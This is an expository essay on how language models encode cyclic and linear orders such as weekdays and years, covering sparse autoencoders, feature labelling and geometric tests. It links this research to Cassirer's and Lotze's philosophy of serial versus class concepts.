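# Ordered and cyclic geometry in language models, and the view of concepts as series

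## What language models hold inside, and what a feature label says

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. It computes long lists of numbers along the way, and researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks work inside, try to find out what those numbers stand for. Among other things, they have found that models represent the values of ordered concepts, such as weekdays, months, years and numbers, at positions that follow the order, on circles, lines or helices.

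The weekdays are the simplest example. A researcher can describe how a model represents them using seven separate labels, "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, each true of some passages and false of all others. Another description is a cycle of seven positions, in which each day is defined by its neighbours. Unlike the labels alone, the cycle lets us work out which day comes two days after Saturday. If we number the positions 0 to 6, the day $n$ days after position $k$ is at position $(k+n) \bmod 7$, the remainder when $k+n$ is divided by 7. Ernst Cassirer drew a similar distinction in 1910, when he argued that a concept is fundamentally a rule that orders its members rather than a class whose members share a property.

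### Tokens, layers and activations

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without a space before it. The model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to every vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens, so the vector for "Monday" after "two days from" differs from the one after "closed on". After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

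An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, write it as $\mathbf{x}_{i,l}$, where $i$ is the token's position and $l$ is the layer. The small version of GPT-2 has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each activation, so a sentence of ten tokens yields 120 activations. We can treat the 768 numbers as the coordinates of a point in 768-dimensional space, then check which points lie close together and whether the points for the seven days of the week lie on a line, on a circle or in no order.

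### Features as directions

Most single neurons, the units in a layer that each output one number, don't have one clear meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They favour superposition as the explanation, meaning that the model represents more properties than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each property. This can work because only a few of the properties are present in any one text.

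A fixed combination of neurons is a direction in activation space. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of furriness. If a model has a direction for it, the activation for a furry thing extends far along that direction and the activation for a smooth thing does not. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations, along one direction or in a small subspace such as a plane. Engels and colleagues formally define a feature as a function that assigns one or more numbers to each input in some subset of all inputs, and the feature is active on that subset. Their example maps each integer token to its value. A single direction can represent this order if the strength along it rises with the value, but it cannot represent a cycle because it has two ends.

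The idea that models work in this way throughout goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Engels and colleagues break it into two claims. One is that every feature lies along a single direction. The other is that an activation is a sparse sum of features, "sparse" meaning that only a few out of a very large stock are active at once. Bricken and colleagues write the sum as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i ,$$

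where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{d}_i$ the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ the strength of that feature on this input (zero for nearly all $i$) and $\mathbf{b}$ a constant vector. The weekday ring, a circle on which the activations for the seven days lie, needs a plane, so it counts against the claim about single directions. It leaves the sparse sum standing: one term of the sum simply becomes a point in a plane instead of a length along a line. That is the revision Engels and colleagues propose.

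The two descriptions imply different distances between weekdays. If each day had its own direction, at right angles to the other six, and every activation had length 1, any two days would be $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, so Monday would be as far from Tuesday as from Thursday. On a circle of radius 1 with the seven days evenly spaced, neighbours are about 0.87 apart, days two steps apart are 1.56 apart, and days three steps apart are 1.95 apart.

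In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. They list the circular weekdays among the counterexamples to the strong version. The weak version is very hard to refute, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers. They propose tying each claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of test inputs. They also found that a 1976 cognitive science paper used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" for the idea that people encode numbers along an imaginary number line, which is a hypothesis about order. In machine learning, the phrase became popular after 2022 as a name for the idea that features are directions, and the survey counts 447 new papers using it in 2025.

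### Sparse autoencoders and their dictionaries

Nobody knows the directions in advance. The most common tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It has two parts. An encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{h}$ into a much longer list $\mathbf{z}$, and typically sets every negative entry to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\mathbf{b} + D\mathbf{z}$, where the columns of the matrix $D$ are directions in activation space. This collection of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises, on average over a great many activations,

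$$\|\mathbf{h} - \mathbf{b} - D\mathbf{z}\|^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(\mathbf{z}) ,$$

which is the form that Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, give in their survey of 138 studies. The squared term punishes poor reconstruction. The term $\Omega$ punishes a list $\mathbf{z}$ with many or large entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

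Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. For GPT-2 small, the researcher Joseph Bloom published dictionaries of 24,576 features each, 32 times the 768 entries in an activation. Recovering 24,576 feature strengths from 768 numbers is possible only because nearly all the strengths are zero.

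Neither term of the formula involves concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the objective rewards good reconstruction and sparsity, which does not establish whether the resulting directions are the ones the model itself uses. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues were agnostic on whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers some theoretical support with a theorem that a sparse system of directions is "rigid" if the space it describes is rich enough, but the theorem assumes that such a system exists.

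### How a feature gets its label

A feature in a dictionary has a number but no name. To name it, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect passages on which the feature is active, and look for what they have in common. Because each dictionary has tens of thousands of features, another language model does this work. The practice goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), for which GPT-4 wrote and scored explanations of every neuron in GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline for autoencoder features. They recorded activations over ten million tokens of text and, for each feature, showed an explainer model 40 snippets of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens emphasised and their strengths listed. The explainer wrote a short description,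 and another model, given only that description, had to judge which new passages would activate the feature.

This test shapes what a label can be. Paulo and colleagues hold that an interpretation should serve as a "binary classifier" that separates activating contexts from the rest. A feature is inactive on almost all text, so a predictor given only whether the feature is on or off, and using its average strength for "on", could account for most of the feature's variation. A label that does well on such a test picks out a set of texts. Labeling a feature "Monday" asserts that it is active on texts about Monday and on no others. The label leaves out how strongly the feature is active, although that strength could carry an order. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* expresses the same idea mathematically. The function $z_i$ determines the situations in which direction $a_i$ is used, and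 can therefore count as a "definition".

Real labels for weekdays are less tidy than the seven in the opening example. The five features below come from Bloom's dictionary for layer 7 of GPT-2 small, where Engels and colleagues found the weekday ring by grouping similar directions. Neuronpedia, a website that displays published dictionaries, gives each of them two labels, one written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and one by GPT-4o mini.

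| Entry | Label by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Label by GPT-4o mini | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia 6531 | days of the week | references to specific days of the week | 0.075% of tokens |
| Neuronpedia 8179 | days of the week | repeated mentions of the word "Monday." | 0.058% |
| Neuronpedia 2592 | phrases related to specific days of the week, particularly Thursday | references to specific days of the week, particularly Thursday | 0.045% |
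| Neuronpedia 20927 | references to days of the week, specifically Sundays | references to Sundays | 0.040% |
| Neuronpedia 4445 | specific days of the week followed by a time indicator | specific days of the week and their associated time references | 0.092% |

One of the two labels for feature 8179 covers all weekdays, and the other covers only Monday. None of the ten labels mentions that one day comes after another. The labelling models' task was to find what one feature's passages share, so this omission is not an error.

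The breadth of a label also depends on which passages the explainer sees. Paulo and colleagues report that the most strongly activating examples lead to narrow labels that miss the rest of the feature's range, while examples sampled from every activation level can lead to labels too broad to be informative. Scoring does not always catch these errors. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every "stop" did well on OpenAI's 2023 score. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a label as a hypothesis. They consider it weakly supported if it rests on selected activating examples, and ask for tests on near misses and similar features.

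Labelling has since improved. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) used an agent to propose competing explanations and test them on prompts written for the purpose. This produced better explanations than a single attempt. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free-form descriptions, which they found vague and inconsistent, with a structured language that was just as accurate. Such methods improve the description of each feature, but they still describe features one at a time.

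### Tools for finding shapes and testing them

Seeing a shape in 768 dimensions requires flattening it. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a cloud of points spreads most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Plotting two of these components gives a flat picture, but researchers have to choose which two. Engels and colleagues usually saw their circles in the second and third components, because the first tracked the intensity of the activation.

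A probe is a simple function, most often linear, that researchers fit to read a known property off an activation. Its accuracy can depend on how they describe the property. Lee and colleagues recount the case of a model trained on records of Othello games, where linear probes for "black stone" against "white stone" reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99 per cent. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change something inside the model and see whether its output changes.

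In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model is running and observe how the output changes. In patching, they replace the activation with one from another run. For example, in the prompt "Two days from Monday is", they might replace an activation with the one the model computed in the same place when the prompt said "Friday". If the answer changes from Wednesday to Sunday, this suggests that the patched activation carried information about the day. However, the patch may have changed the answer through a route that the model had not been using, as in a case described by Lamsiyah and colleagues.

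Steering moves an activation along a chosen path, usually by adding a vector to it. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) explains that this should work if activations are sums of features, because adding $\sum_i \delta_i \mathbf{w}_i$ raises the strength of each feature $i$ by $\delta_i$. In the best-known demonstration, which Lee and colleagues cite, Anthropic's researchers increased the strength of a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. Steering along a single direction can only raise or lower a feature's strength. On a ring, a straight push from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the circle, where no weekday lies, while a path along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

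Seven labels for the days of the week don't include their order, so someone has to add it. A circle of seven unlabeled positions includes the order but still needs the names, since nothing in the circle marks one position as Monday. If the values of a concept lie in order on one shape, does that order describe the concept better than a list of labels does?

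## Class concepts and serial concepts in philosophy

Long before research on neural networks, philosophers debated whether concepts in general are classes or series. On the older view, which goes back to Aristotle and still appeared in nineteenth-century logic textbooks, a concept is a class of things that share certain properties, or marks. The German philosopher Hermann Lotze found a fault in this account in 1874, and in 1910 Cassirer proposed his ordering rules, or serial concepts, in its place.

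### Classes and their shared marks

On the traditional account, we form the concept "tree" by comparing oaks, beeches and birches, ignoring their differences and keeping what they have in common. Repeating this step gives us more general concepts. We get "mammal" by ignoring the differences between humans, dogs and tigers, and "animal" by ignoring those between mammals and other animals. The most general concept is "thing", or "something". Logicians call this hierarchy the Porphyrian tree.

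Every concept in the tree has an extension, the set of things it applies to, and an intension, the set of marks those things share. As one grows, the other shrinks. For example, "mammal" applies to more things than "human" and has fewer marks. In *Substance and Function* (1910), Cassirer pointed out that this leads to the concept "something", which applies to everything and has no marks. He argued that we expect a scientific concept to make a vague idea more definite, so we should be suspicious of the steps in a procedure that ends in an empty concept.

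Formal concept analysis is an exact mathematical version of the class view. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) uses it to explain that view. The analysis starts from a table of objects and the properties each one has. A concept is a pair $(E, I)$, where $I$ contains exactly the properties that all the objects in $E$ share, and $E$, the concept's extension, contains exactly the objects that have all the properties in $I$. One concept lies below another if its extension is contained in the other's.

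The class view orders concepts from narrower to wider, with "human" below "mammal" and "mammal" below "animal", but it does not order the members of any one concept. If the table has the seven days as its objects, one property that they all share ("day of the week") and one property unique to each day, then any shuffle of the days, such as swapping Monday with Thursday, leaves the structure unchanged. Of the $7! = 5{,}040$ shuffles, only seven preserve the relation "is the day after", namely those that move every day forward by the same number of places, from 0 to 6.

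Mathematically, we could add a column for "comes the day after Monday" to the table, but the tradition had a philosophical reason not to. Aristotle took the basic realities to be things with properties, and treated a thing's relations to other things as external additions that do not affect its nature. Cassirer notes that logic textbooks therefore counted relations among the "non-essential" properties, which a definition could leave out.

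### Cherries and raw meat

Lotze objects that any two things share some marks. Cherries and raw meat are both red, juicy and edible, so the procedure that gave us "tree" also gives us "red juicy food", a concept that does not help us understand either. Cassirer, who borrows the example, concludes that people who form concepts by abstraction must use some further criterion to decide which shared marks matter.

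Aristotle had a criterion for which marks to keep. He held that a biological species is a real form that guides each animal's growth, and that the marks to keep are those that belong to this form. This is why Cassirer speaks of the "substance-concept". He never gives the term a one-line definition, and he uses it for both a claim in logic, that concepts collect shared marks, and a claim in metaphysics, that things with their properties come before relations. Cassirer argued that later critics gave up the metaphysical claim but kept the logical one. George Berkeley and John Stuart Mill compared ideas in the mind instead of things in the world, but they still took a concept to be whatever the compared items have in common. They therefore still faced Lotze's problem, but no longer had Aristotle's answer to it.

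Otsuka holds that formal concept analysis escapes the objection. If we group cherries and meat together, we must also include everything else that has all the marks they share, such as tomatoes, so arbitrary collections do not count as concepts.

This only partly solves the problem, because the rule excludes a concept whose only members are cherries and meat but still allows "red juicy food". If the table has columns for red, juicy and edible, the rule returns exactly that concept. To avoid this, whoever draws up the table has to leave such columns out, and Otsuka himself says that choosing the relevant attributes takes expert knowledge.

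Lotze's own remedy was to change the formula for a concept. The traditional account treats a concept $S$ as a plain sum of marks,

$$S = a + b + c + d ,$$

in which every mark counts equally and none depends on another. Lotze proposed

$$S = F(a, b, c, \dots) ,$$

where $F$ stands for the particular way in which the marks fit together. Otsuka's illustration is the concept "animal". Every kind of animal has some way of moving, of breathing and of reproducing, and a dog walks, has lungs and bears live young. These marks also constrain each other, so that an animal that flies usually has lungs and not gills. No comparable constraint ties the redness of cherries and meat to their being edible.

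Lotze also saw that when we form a general concept, we replace the marks that differ with variables rather than simply deleting them. To get from gold, silver, copper and lead to "metal", we drop the yellow of gold and the density of lead, but we keep the thought that a metal has some colour and some density. Cassirer added that a variable makes sense only together with its range of possible values, so someone who has the concept "metal" must also retain the whole series of colours and the whole series of densities.

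### The rule that generates a series

Cassirer found the model for his alternative in mathematics. The eighteenth-century mathematician Johann Heinrich Lambert had remarked that philosophers abstract easily but struggle to get back to particular cases, because they have discarded the details. A mathematician who generalises a formula can still derive the special cases from it. For example, the equation $x^2 + k y^2 = 1$ gives a circle when $k = 1$, an ellipse for other positive values of $k$ and a hyperbola for negative ones.

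Cassirer quotes a smaller example from the logician Moritz Drobisch. The problem is to find two whole numbers that add up to 25, the first divisible by 2 and the second by 3. The answers are $22 - 6z$ and $6z + 3$, where $z$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gives 22 and 3, 16 and 9, 10 and 15, 4 and 21. The three conditions already pick out these four pairs, as a list of shared marks would. With the formula, we can also produce the pairs one after another and see that each step moves 6 from the first number to the second.

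Cassirer generalised from such cases. In his account, the members of a series $a, b, c, \dots$ are united by a relation that stays the same from each member to the next, which he writes as $F(a, b)$, $F(b, c)$ and so on. The relation is neither another member of the series nor an ingredient found in every member. Members may be linked by a shared mark, but they can also follow each other by size, by position in space or time, or by cause and effect. Cassirer calls a concept based on such a relation a "function-concept".

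Lotze's $F$ relates the marks of one thing to each other, such as a dog's legs and its lungs, while Cassirer's leads from one member of a series to another, as from Monday to Tuesday. Cassirer presents his view as completing Lotze's, but one can hold either without the other, since a constraint among marks need not put anything in order.

Giovanelli, in *Cassirer and the Arithmetization of Physics*, reads Cassirer's theory of concept formation as a theory of sequence formation (*Reihenbildung*). He prefers "sequence" to the usual translation "series" because in present-day mathematics a series is a sum of terms, and Cassirer meant an ordered succession. Giovanelli finds two claims in the theory. The structural claim is that a member has no identity apart from its relations to the other members. The constructive claim is that the relation produces the members, as repeatedly adding one produces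 the numbers. Seven points in the right order on a circle would be evidence for something like the structural claim. For the constructive claim, we would also need to find a constant step from each point to the next.

Cassirer's theory is partly normative, an account of what science aims at when it forms concepts, and Giovanelli also stresses that Cassirer was not describing how the mind works. Cassirer himself dismissed the question of whether people form a general image of a class as a psychological side issue. An experiment on people or neural networks therefore can't refute him directly, though it can show whether a system represents something in the form he described.

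### Numbers as positions

Cassirer's main example is the whole numbers. Mill had tried to fit them into the class view by treating "three" as a property we abstract from groups of three pebbles. Cassirer replied that 753,684 differs from the number before it as sharply as three differs from two, yet nobody has a distinct impression of 753,684 pebbles.

He turned instead to the mathematician Richard Dedekind, who derived arithmetic from order alone. Dedekind starts with a first element and a rule $\varphi$ that assigns to each element a unique successor and never leads back to an earlier one. The numbers are then

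$$1,\quad \varphi(1),\quad \varphi(\varphi(1)),\quad \dots$$

and we disregard everything about these elements except that they are distinct and stand in this order. To add $b$ to $a$, we start at $a$ and count on $b$ steps. To count a collection, we assign its things to successive positions and read off the last position we reach. On this account there is nothing more to being 3 than coming after 2 and before 4.

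Bertrand Russell objected that this description fits any endless progression equally well, so the numbers would need some nature of their own to set them apart, as points differ from instants. Cassirer answered that the objection misses the aim of the theory, which is to treat numbers as objects whose whole content consists in their relations to each other.

The view that a member of a series is nothing more than its position is convincing for numbers but much less so for weekdays. The seven notes of the major scale, starting from C, form a cycle with the same structure as the week. If position were everything, nothing would distinguish Monday from C. The concept of Monday evidently includes more, such as its name and the start of the working week. The days also break one of Dedekind's conditions, since the successor of Sunday is a day we have already passed. Cassirer held that an order always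 rests on an asymmetrical relation, one that cannot hold both ways. But in a cycle, Tuesday comes after Monday, and Monday comes after Tuesday six days later. A cyclic order needs a relation between three members at a time, so his definition has to be widened to cover the week.

Gottlob Frege, and after him Russell, gave the class view a far stronger defence than Mill's by defining numbers in terms of classes. Two classes have the same number if we can pair their members one to one, and the number of a class is, roughly, the class of all classes that we can pair with it in this way. The number three, for example, contains every trio.

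Cassirer objected to Russell's definition of numbers in terms of classes. He argued that pairing the members of two collections shows that they have equally many members, but not how many. In his view, a property shared by all trios becomes a number only when it has a place before or after other such properties, and that place is what mathematicians use. He also argued that the definition is circular, because defining a class of two requires a member $x$ and a member $y$ different from it, which he thought already treats them as first and second.

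The charge of circularity fails. If $x$ differs from $y$, then $y$ differs from $x$, so we can exchange the two letters in Russell's definition without changing it. The definition presupposes the relation of difference, but no order. Frege could also recover the order of the numbers from his classes. The number $n$ comes directly after $m$ if removing one member from some class of $n$ members leaves $m$ members. Cassirer called this a roundabout way of saying that each number has one unit more than the last, and it may be, but the definition works. Dedekind derives counting from order and Frege derives order from counting, so neither derivation shows which of them is basic.

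### From comparison to series

The example of number rests on a general argument that every concept depends on a series. The argument starts from Lotze's point, which is hard to deny, that any collection of things shares some marks, so finding shared marks cannot be enough to form a concept.

Cassirer adds that we can find a similarity only by comparing things in some definite respect. Two leaves may be alike in colour but not in shape, so whether they are similar has no clear answer until we choose which to compare. Their likeness is also not a further sensation alongside the green of each leaf. This is plausible too, but a defender of the class view can accept it and reply that the respect in which we compare things is simply the mark.

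Cassirer argues that to compare many things in one respect, we have to go from one to the next while holding a relation constant, which amounts to arranging them in a series. If so, a class whose members share a property is just a series in which the constant relation is sameness, and the rule that orders a series is more basic than the class.

But sameness does not put things in order. If the oak leaf has the same colour as the beech leaf, the beech leaf has the same colour as the oak leaf, and we can go through a heap of leaves in any sequence and end up with the same class. Contrasting Frege with Dedekind, Giovanelli notes that an equivalence relation, such as "has the same colour as", divides things into classes, while an order relation produces a sequence. Cassirer's argument supports the conclusion that class concepts depend on relations, but not the stronger conclusion that they depend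 on order, which is the only one that would lead anybody to look for concepts laid out on lines and circles. To support the stronger conclusion, he has to rely on the success of serial concepts in mathematics and physics.

### Three objections to the contrast

A set theorist might object that the contrast is empty because an order is itself a class. We can identify the relation between each day and the next with a class of seven ordered pairs: (Monday, Tuesday), (Tuesday, Wednesday) and so on up to (Sunday, Monday). We can then remove the order inside each pair by following Kazimierz Kuratowski and defining $(a, b)$ as the class $\{\{a\}, \{a, b\}\}$, whose members have no order among themselves. The reduction is sound, so classes can express order.

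The remaining dispute is whether classes explain relations or relations explain classes. Seven days give 49 possible ordered pairs, which can form $2^{49}$ classes, more than 560 trillion. In the class that represents the order of the days, the pairs share the mark that the second day comes after the first. That mark is the relation itself, so the class view succeeds by using what Cassirer wanted to put first.

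A defender of classes can say that nobody needs the rule, because a list of the seven pairs is enough. From (Saturday, Sunday) and (Sunday, Monday) we can work out that two days after Saturday is Monday. This reply fails for the numbers, since no finite list covers them all, but it is a strong one for the week. The rule "go on one place" doesn't even generate the names of the days, which we have to learn one at a time. So Cassirer's case is weakest for short cycles. Whether a given system stores seven separate pairs or applies the same operation to every day is still a factual question.

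Concepts like "dog" and "chair" raise a different difficulty, because there is no obvious series of dogs. Cassirer partly concedes this when he says that Aristotle's theory fits the sciences that classify things such as olive trees, horses and lions, but breaks down in geometry. He extends the serial view to the physical world through measurement. The positions of a falling body at successive moments form a series, although the body itself is not a member of one. The law of falling bodies gives each position as a function of time.

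One might treat "dog" similarly, as a combination of series such as size, coat length and skull shape, with constraints between them. This account keeps Lotze's idea of marks that constrain each other, but it does not put dogs themselves in order, and it still needs a boundary to exclude wolves. A series can do some of what a class does. Cassirer cites the logician Benno Erdmann, who observed that we need to see a new shade of colour only once to form a definite concept of it, because we can place it among the shades we know. But the serial view remains unproven here as a claim about all concepts.

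Every series also determines a class, the class of its members. Whoever knows the cycle of the week knows which seven days belong to it. Cassirer could accept this, because the class doesn't determine the series. Seven things can be arranged in a cycle in $6! = 720$ different orders, so we can't recover the order of the week from the class of seven days alone. But the order doesn't contain everything we know about the days either. "Weekend" is a class of two neighbouring days, and nothing in the cycle distinguishes Saturday and Sunday from any other two neighbours.

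### Otsuka's four approaches

Otsuka connects these old views to machine learning. He sorts theories of concepts by the mathematics that suits them, and traces his functional approach to Lotze and Cassirer.

| Approach in Otsuka | What a concept is | Mathematics | Use in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractionism | a class with shared marks | lattices | expert systems |
| Similarity | a cluster of things that resemble each other | spaces with distances | word vectors |
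| Functional | a constraint on how features can combine | manifolds | models that generate images |
| Invariance | a rule for how things can change | groups of transformations | image recognition |

Otsuka's approach follows Lotze's $F$ more closely than Cassirer's, so the word "functional" can mislead here. His simplest example is the equation $x^2 + y^2 = 1$. Of all the points in a plane, only those on a circle satisfy it. The circle is a manifold, a smooth curve or surface inside a larger space. Similarly, if people's height and weight depended closely on each other, the points for actual people would lie near a curve instead of filling the plane. Two points could then be close in the plane but far apart along the curve, and the distance along the curve would be the better measure of how similar two people are.

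Otsuka's main illustration is the variational autoencoder, a network that turns images into points in a low-dimensional space and turns points back into images. If we move along a path between the points for two faces, the network produces a gradual change from one face to the other, for instance from a face with glasses to one without. He takes this as a sign that the network represents faces as a manifold. He compares only the mathematics and does not claim that human brains work this way.

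A constraint of this kind does not determine an order. We can assign the seven days of the week to seven evenly spaced points on the circle in 5,040 ways, and all of them satisfy $x^2 + y^2 = 1$.

The invariance approach suits cyclic concepts better. Otsuka derives it partly from a 1944 paper in which Cassirer connected perception with the mathematics of groups. A group is a collection of transformations that includes doing nothing and an inverse for each transformation, and whose transformations combine associatively. Moves of 0 to 6 days around the week form a group, since we can undo a move of two days by moving forward five more. Adding whole numbers doesn't form a group on Dedekind's series, because we can't step back from 1. Cassirer, following Carl Friedrich Gauss, obtained the negative numbers by reversing the relation between neighbours, and with those included the steps do form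 a group.

Let $g$ be a transformation of the things themselves and $\phi(x)$ the representation of a thing $x$. The representation is invariant if $\phi(g(x)) = \phi(x)$, so that the change in the thing makes no difference to it. It is equivariant if the representation changes in step with the thing,

$$\phi(g(x)) = \psi(g)\,\phi(x) ,$$

where $\psi(g)$ is the matching transformation of representations. When we move from Monday to Tuesday, the answer to "Is this a day of the week?" is invariant and the position in the week is equivariant. The class concept and the serial concept both have a place in this scheme. On a circle, $\psi(g)$ for one day is a turn of $360/7 \approx 51.4$ degrees, and seven such turns lead back to the start.

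However, equivariance alone doesn't favour a circle. Seven perpendicular directions also satisfy the equation if $\psi(g)$ sends Monday's direction to Tuesday's, Tuesday's to Wednesday's and so on. All 5,040 shuffles of the days leave the distances between these directions unchanged, whereas only 14 do so for seven evenly spaced points on a circle. Those 14 are seven rotations and seven reflections. The reflections reverse the order of the days, so the distances alone don't determine which way round the week runs.

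## Linear order, cyclic order and how to test for them

The days of the week have a cyclic order, while the whole numbers have a linear one, and an experiment designed to find one kind of order can miss the other. Before looking at the experiments, we need to define both kinds exactly and establish what a ring of points would and would not prove.

### Orders of pairs and orders of triples

A linear order is a relation between two things at a time, written $a < b$ and read as "$a$ comes before $b$". Of any two different members, exactly one comes before the other. If $a$ comes before $b$ and $b$ comes before $c$, then $a$ comes before $c$. The whole numbers and the years satisfy these conditions. The weekdays don't, because going once round the week would put Monday before itself.

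A cyclic order is a relation among three things. The notation $[a, b, c]$ means that, going on from $a$, one meets $b$ before $c$. For example, [Monday, Wednesday, Saturday] is true and [Monday, Saturday, Wednesday] is false. Mathematicians require four things of such a relation:

- If $[a, b, c]$, then $[b, c, a]$, so it doesn't matter where we start.
- If $[a, b, c]$, then not $[c, b, a]$, so the direction does matter.
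- If $[a, b, c]$ and $[a, c, d]$, then $[a, b, d]$.
- For any three different members, either $[a, b, c]$ or $[c, b, a]$.

We can turn a cyclic order into a linear one by cutting it. The week can be cut in seven places, and calendars that begin on Sunday cut it in a different place from those that begin on Monday. We can also close any linear order into a cycle by letting the first member follow the last. So even if the activations for Monday to Sunday appear in the right sequence along some curve, their order could be linear or cyclic. We can distinguish the two by the distance between Sunday and Monday, which are neighbours on a ring but at opposite ends of a line.

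Months are cyclic like weekdays. Calendar dates have both a cyclic and a linear order, because 7 October recurs every year but 7 October 2027 is later than 7 October 2026. Even for a date without a year, either order can be relevant, depending on the question. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, gave models short texts in which three people each take a bus on some date, and asked who did so first. 1 January and 31 December are as far apart as two dates can be for that question, but practically the same for a question about the weather.

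### What distances add

An order tells us what comes next but not how far away it is. For that we need a metric, which assigns a distance to every pair. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, go so far as to define a feature as a set of values together with a metric. For years they use $|x - y|$. For dates, numbered from 0 to 364, they use

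$$d(x, y) = \min(|x - y|,\; 365 - |x - y|) ,$$

which puts 31 December one day from 1 January instead of 364.

A representation can preserve the order of a series but distort its distances, so a test for equal spacing alone can reject a nearly perfect order. Modell and colleagues measured how far along a curve each year of the twentieth century lies in GPT-2's activations. The Spearman rank correlation with the calendar, which is 1 when two sequences have the same order, was over 0.99. But the distance along the curve between years $x$ and $y$ did not match $|x - y|$, because recent years were too far apart. The distances fitted much better when the researchers replaced each year by $\log(2019 - \text{year})$ (GPT-2 was released in 2019). On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

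For the weekdays, the simplest ring is a regular heptagon on a circle of radius 1. Two days that are $k$ steps apart, with $k$ equal to 1, 2 or 3, are at a distance of

$$2 \sin\!\left(\frac{\pi k}{7}\right) ,$$

which gives the earlier figures of 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95, against 1.41 for any two orthogonal unit vectors. Since we could multiply every activation by the same number without changing anything of interest, the ratio is more telling than the distances themselves. The farthest day is 2.25 times as far away as the nearest on the heptagon, and exactly as far away with orthogonal vectors.

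Real activations could fall in between, because a model can have both a ring and seven separate labels. Suppose that each day has a position on the heptagon plus a component of length 1 in its own direction, at right angles to the heptagon's plane and to the other days' directions. By Pythagoras, the three distances become 1.66, 2.11 and 2.41, and the ratio falls to 1.45. A plot of the first two principal components would still show a perfect heptagon, because the days spread most widely in its plane, so a ring in such a plot doesn't rule out other structure.

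### How much a match with the calendar proves

The seven days can be arranged on a circle in $6!/2 = 360$ ways, and the twelve months in $11!/2 = 19{,}958{,}400$, if rotations and reflections of an arrangement count as the same. A random arrangement therefore has a 1 in 360 chance of matching the calendar order for the days, and about a 1 in 20 million chance for the months.

These odds assume a single attempt. A researcher who looks at four planes in each of GPT-2's twelve layers has 48 chances to find a match, and the probability of at least one by luck could be as high as 13 per cent for the days. For the months it would still be below one in 400,000. The months are therefore much stronger evidence, although people usually cite the days. A match rules out only luck and does not explain why the order is there.

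How a researcher finds the plane also matters. A linear map can send seven orthogonal vectors to any seven points, including a heptagon with the days in calendar order or in any of the 359 other orders. Fitting such a map using the names of the days will therefore always produce a ring, given enough dimensions. Leaving a day out of the fit exposes this mistake, whereas testing the map on new sentences doesn't, because they are about the same seven days. If the activations lie on a ring, a map fitted to six days puts the seventh in the right place, but if they are orthogonal, the smallest map that fits the six sends the seventh to the centre of the circle. Principal component analysis avoids the problem because it doesn't use the names.

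Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested for order without needing a plane. They averaged the activations for each day over many prompts, then found the shortest round trip through the seven averages in the full activation space. In every case the shortest trip visited the days in calendar order. On a regular heptagon of radius 1, that trip has length 6.07 and the next shortest has length 7.47, while for orthogonal vectors all 360 trips are equally long. The method also works for a bent or lopsided ring. It is less useful for a linear order, because a round trip through seven points on a line can visit some of them on the way out and the rest on the way back, so sixteen different trips tie for shortest.

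All these checks start from one expected shape. Tiblias and colleagues instead let several shapes compete. For each candidate, such as a line, a circle or a set of unordered clusters, they write down the ideal distance $d_{ij}$ between every two values. They then fit a linear map $P$ that brings the activations $\mathbf{x}_i$ as close as possible to those distances, and measure the error on activations they had held back:

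$$\text{stress} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} \left( \|P\mathbf{x}_i - P\mathbf{x}_j\| - d_{ij} \right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2} .$$

The shape with the lowest stress fits best. Since the scores are often close, the researchers prefer a shape only if its stress is significantly lower than that of every other shape.

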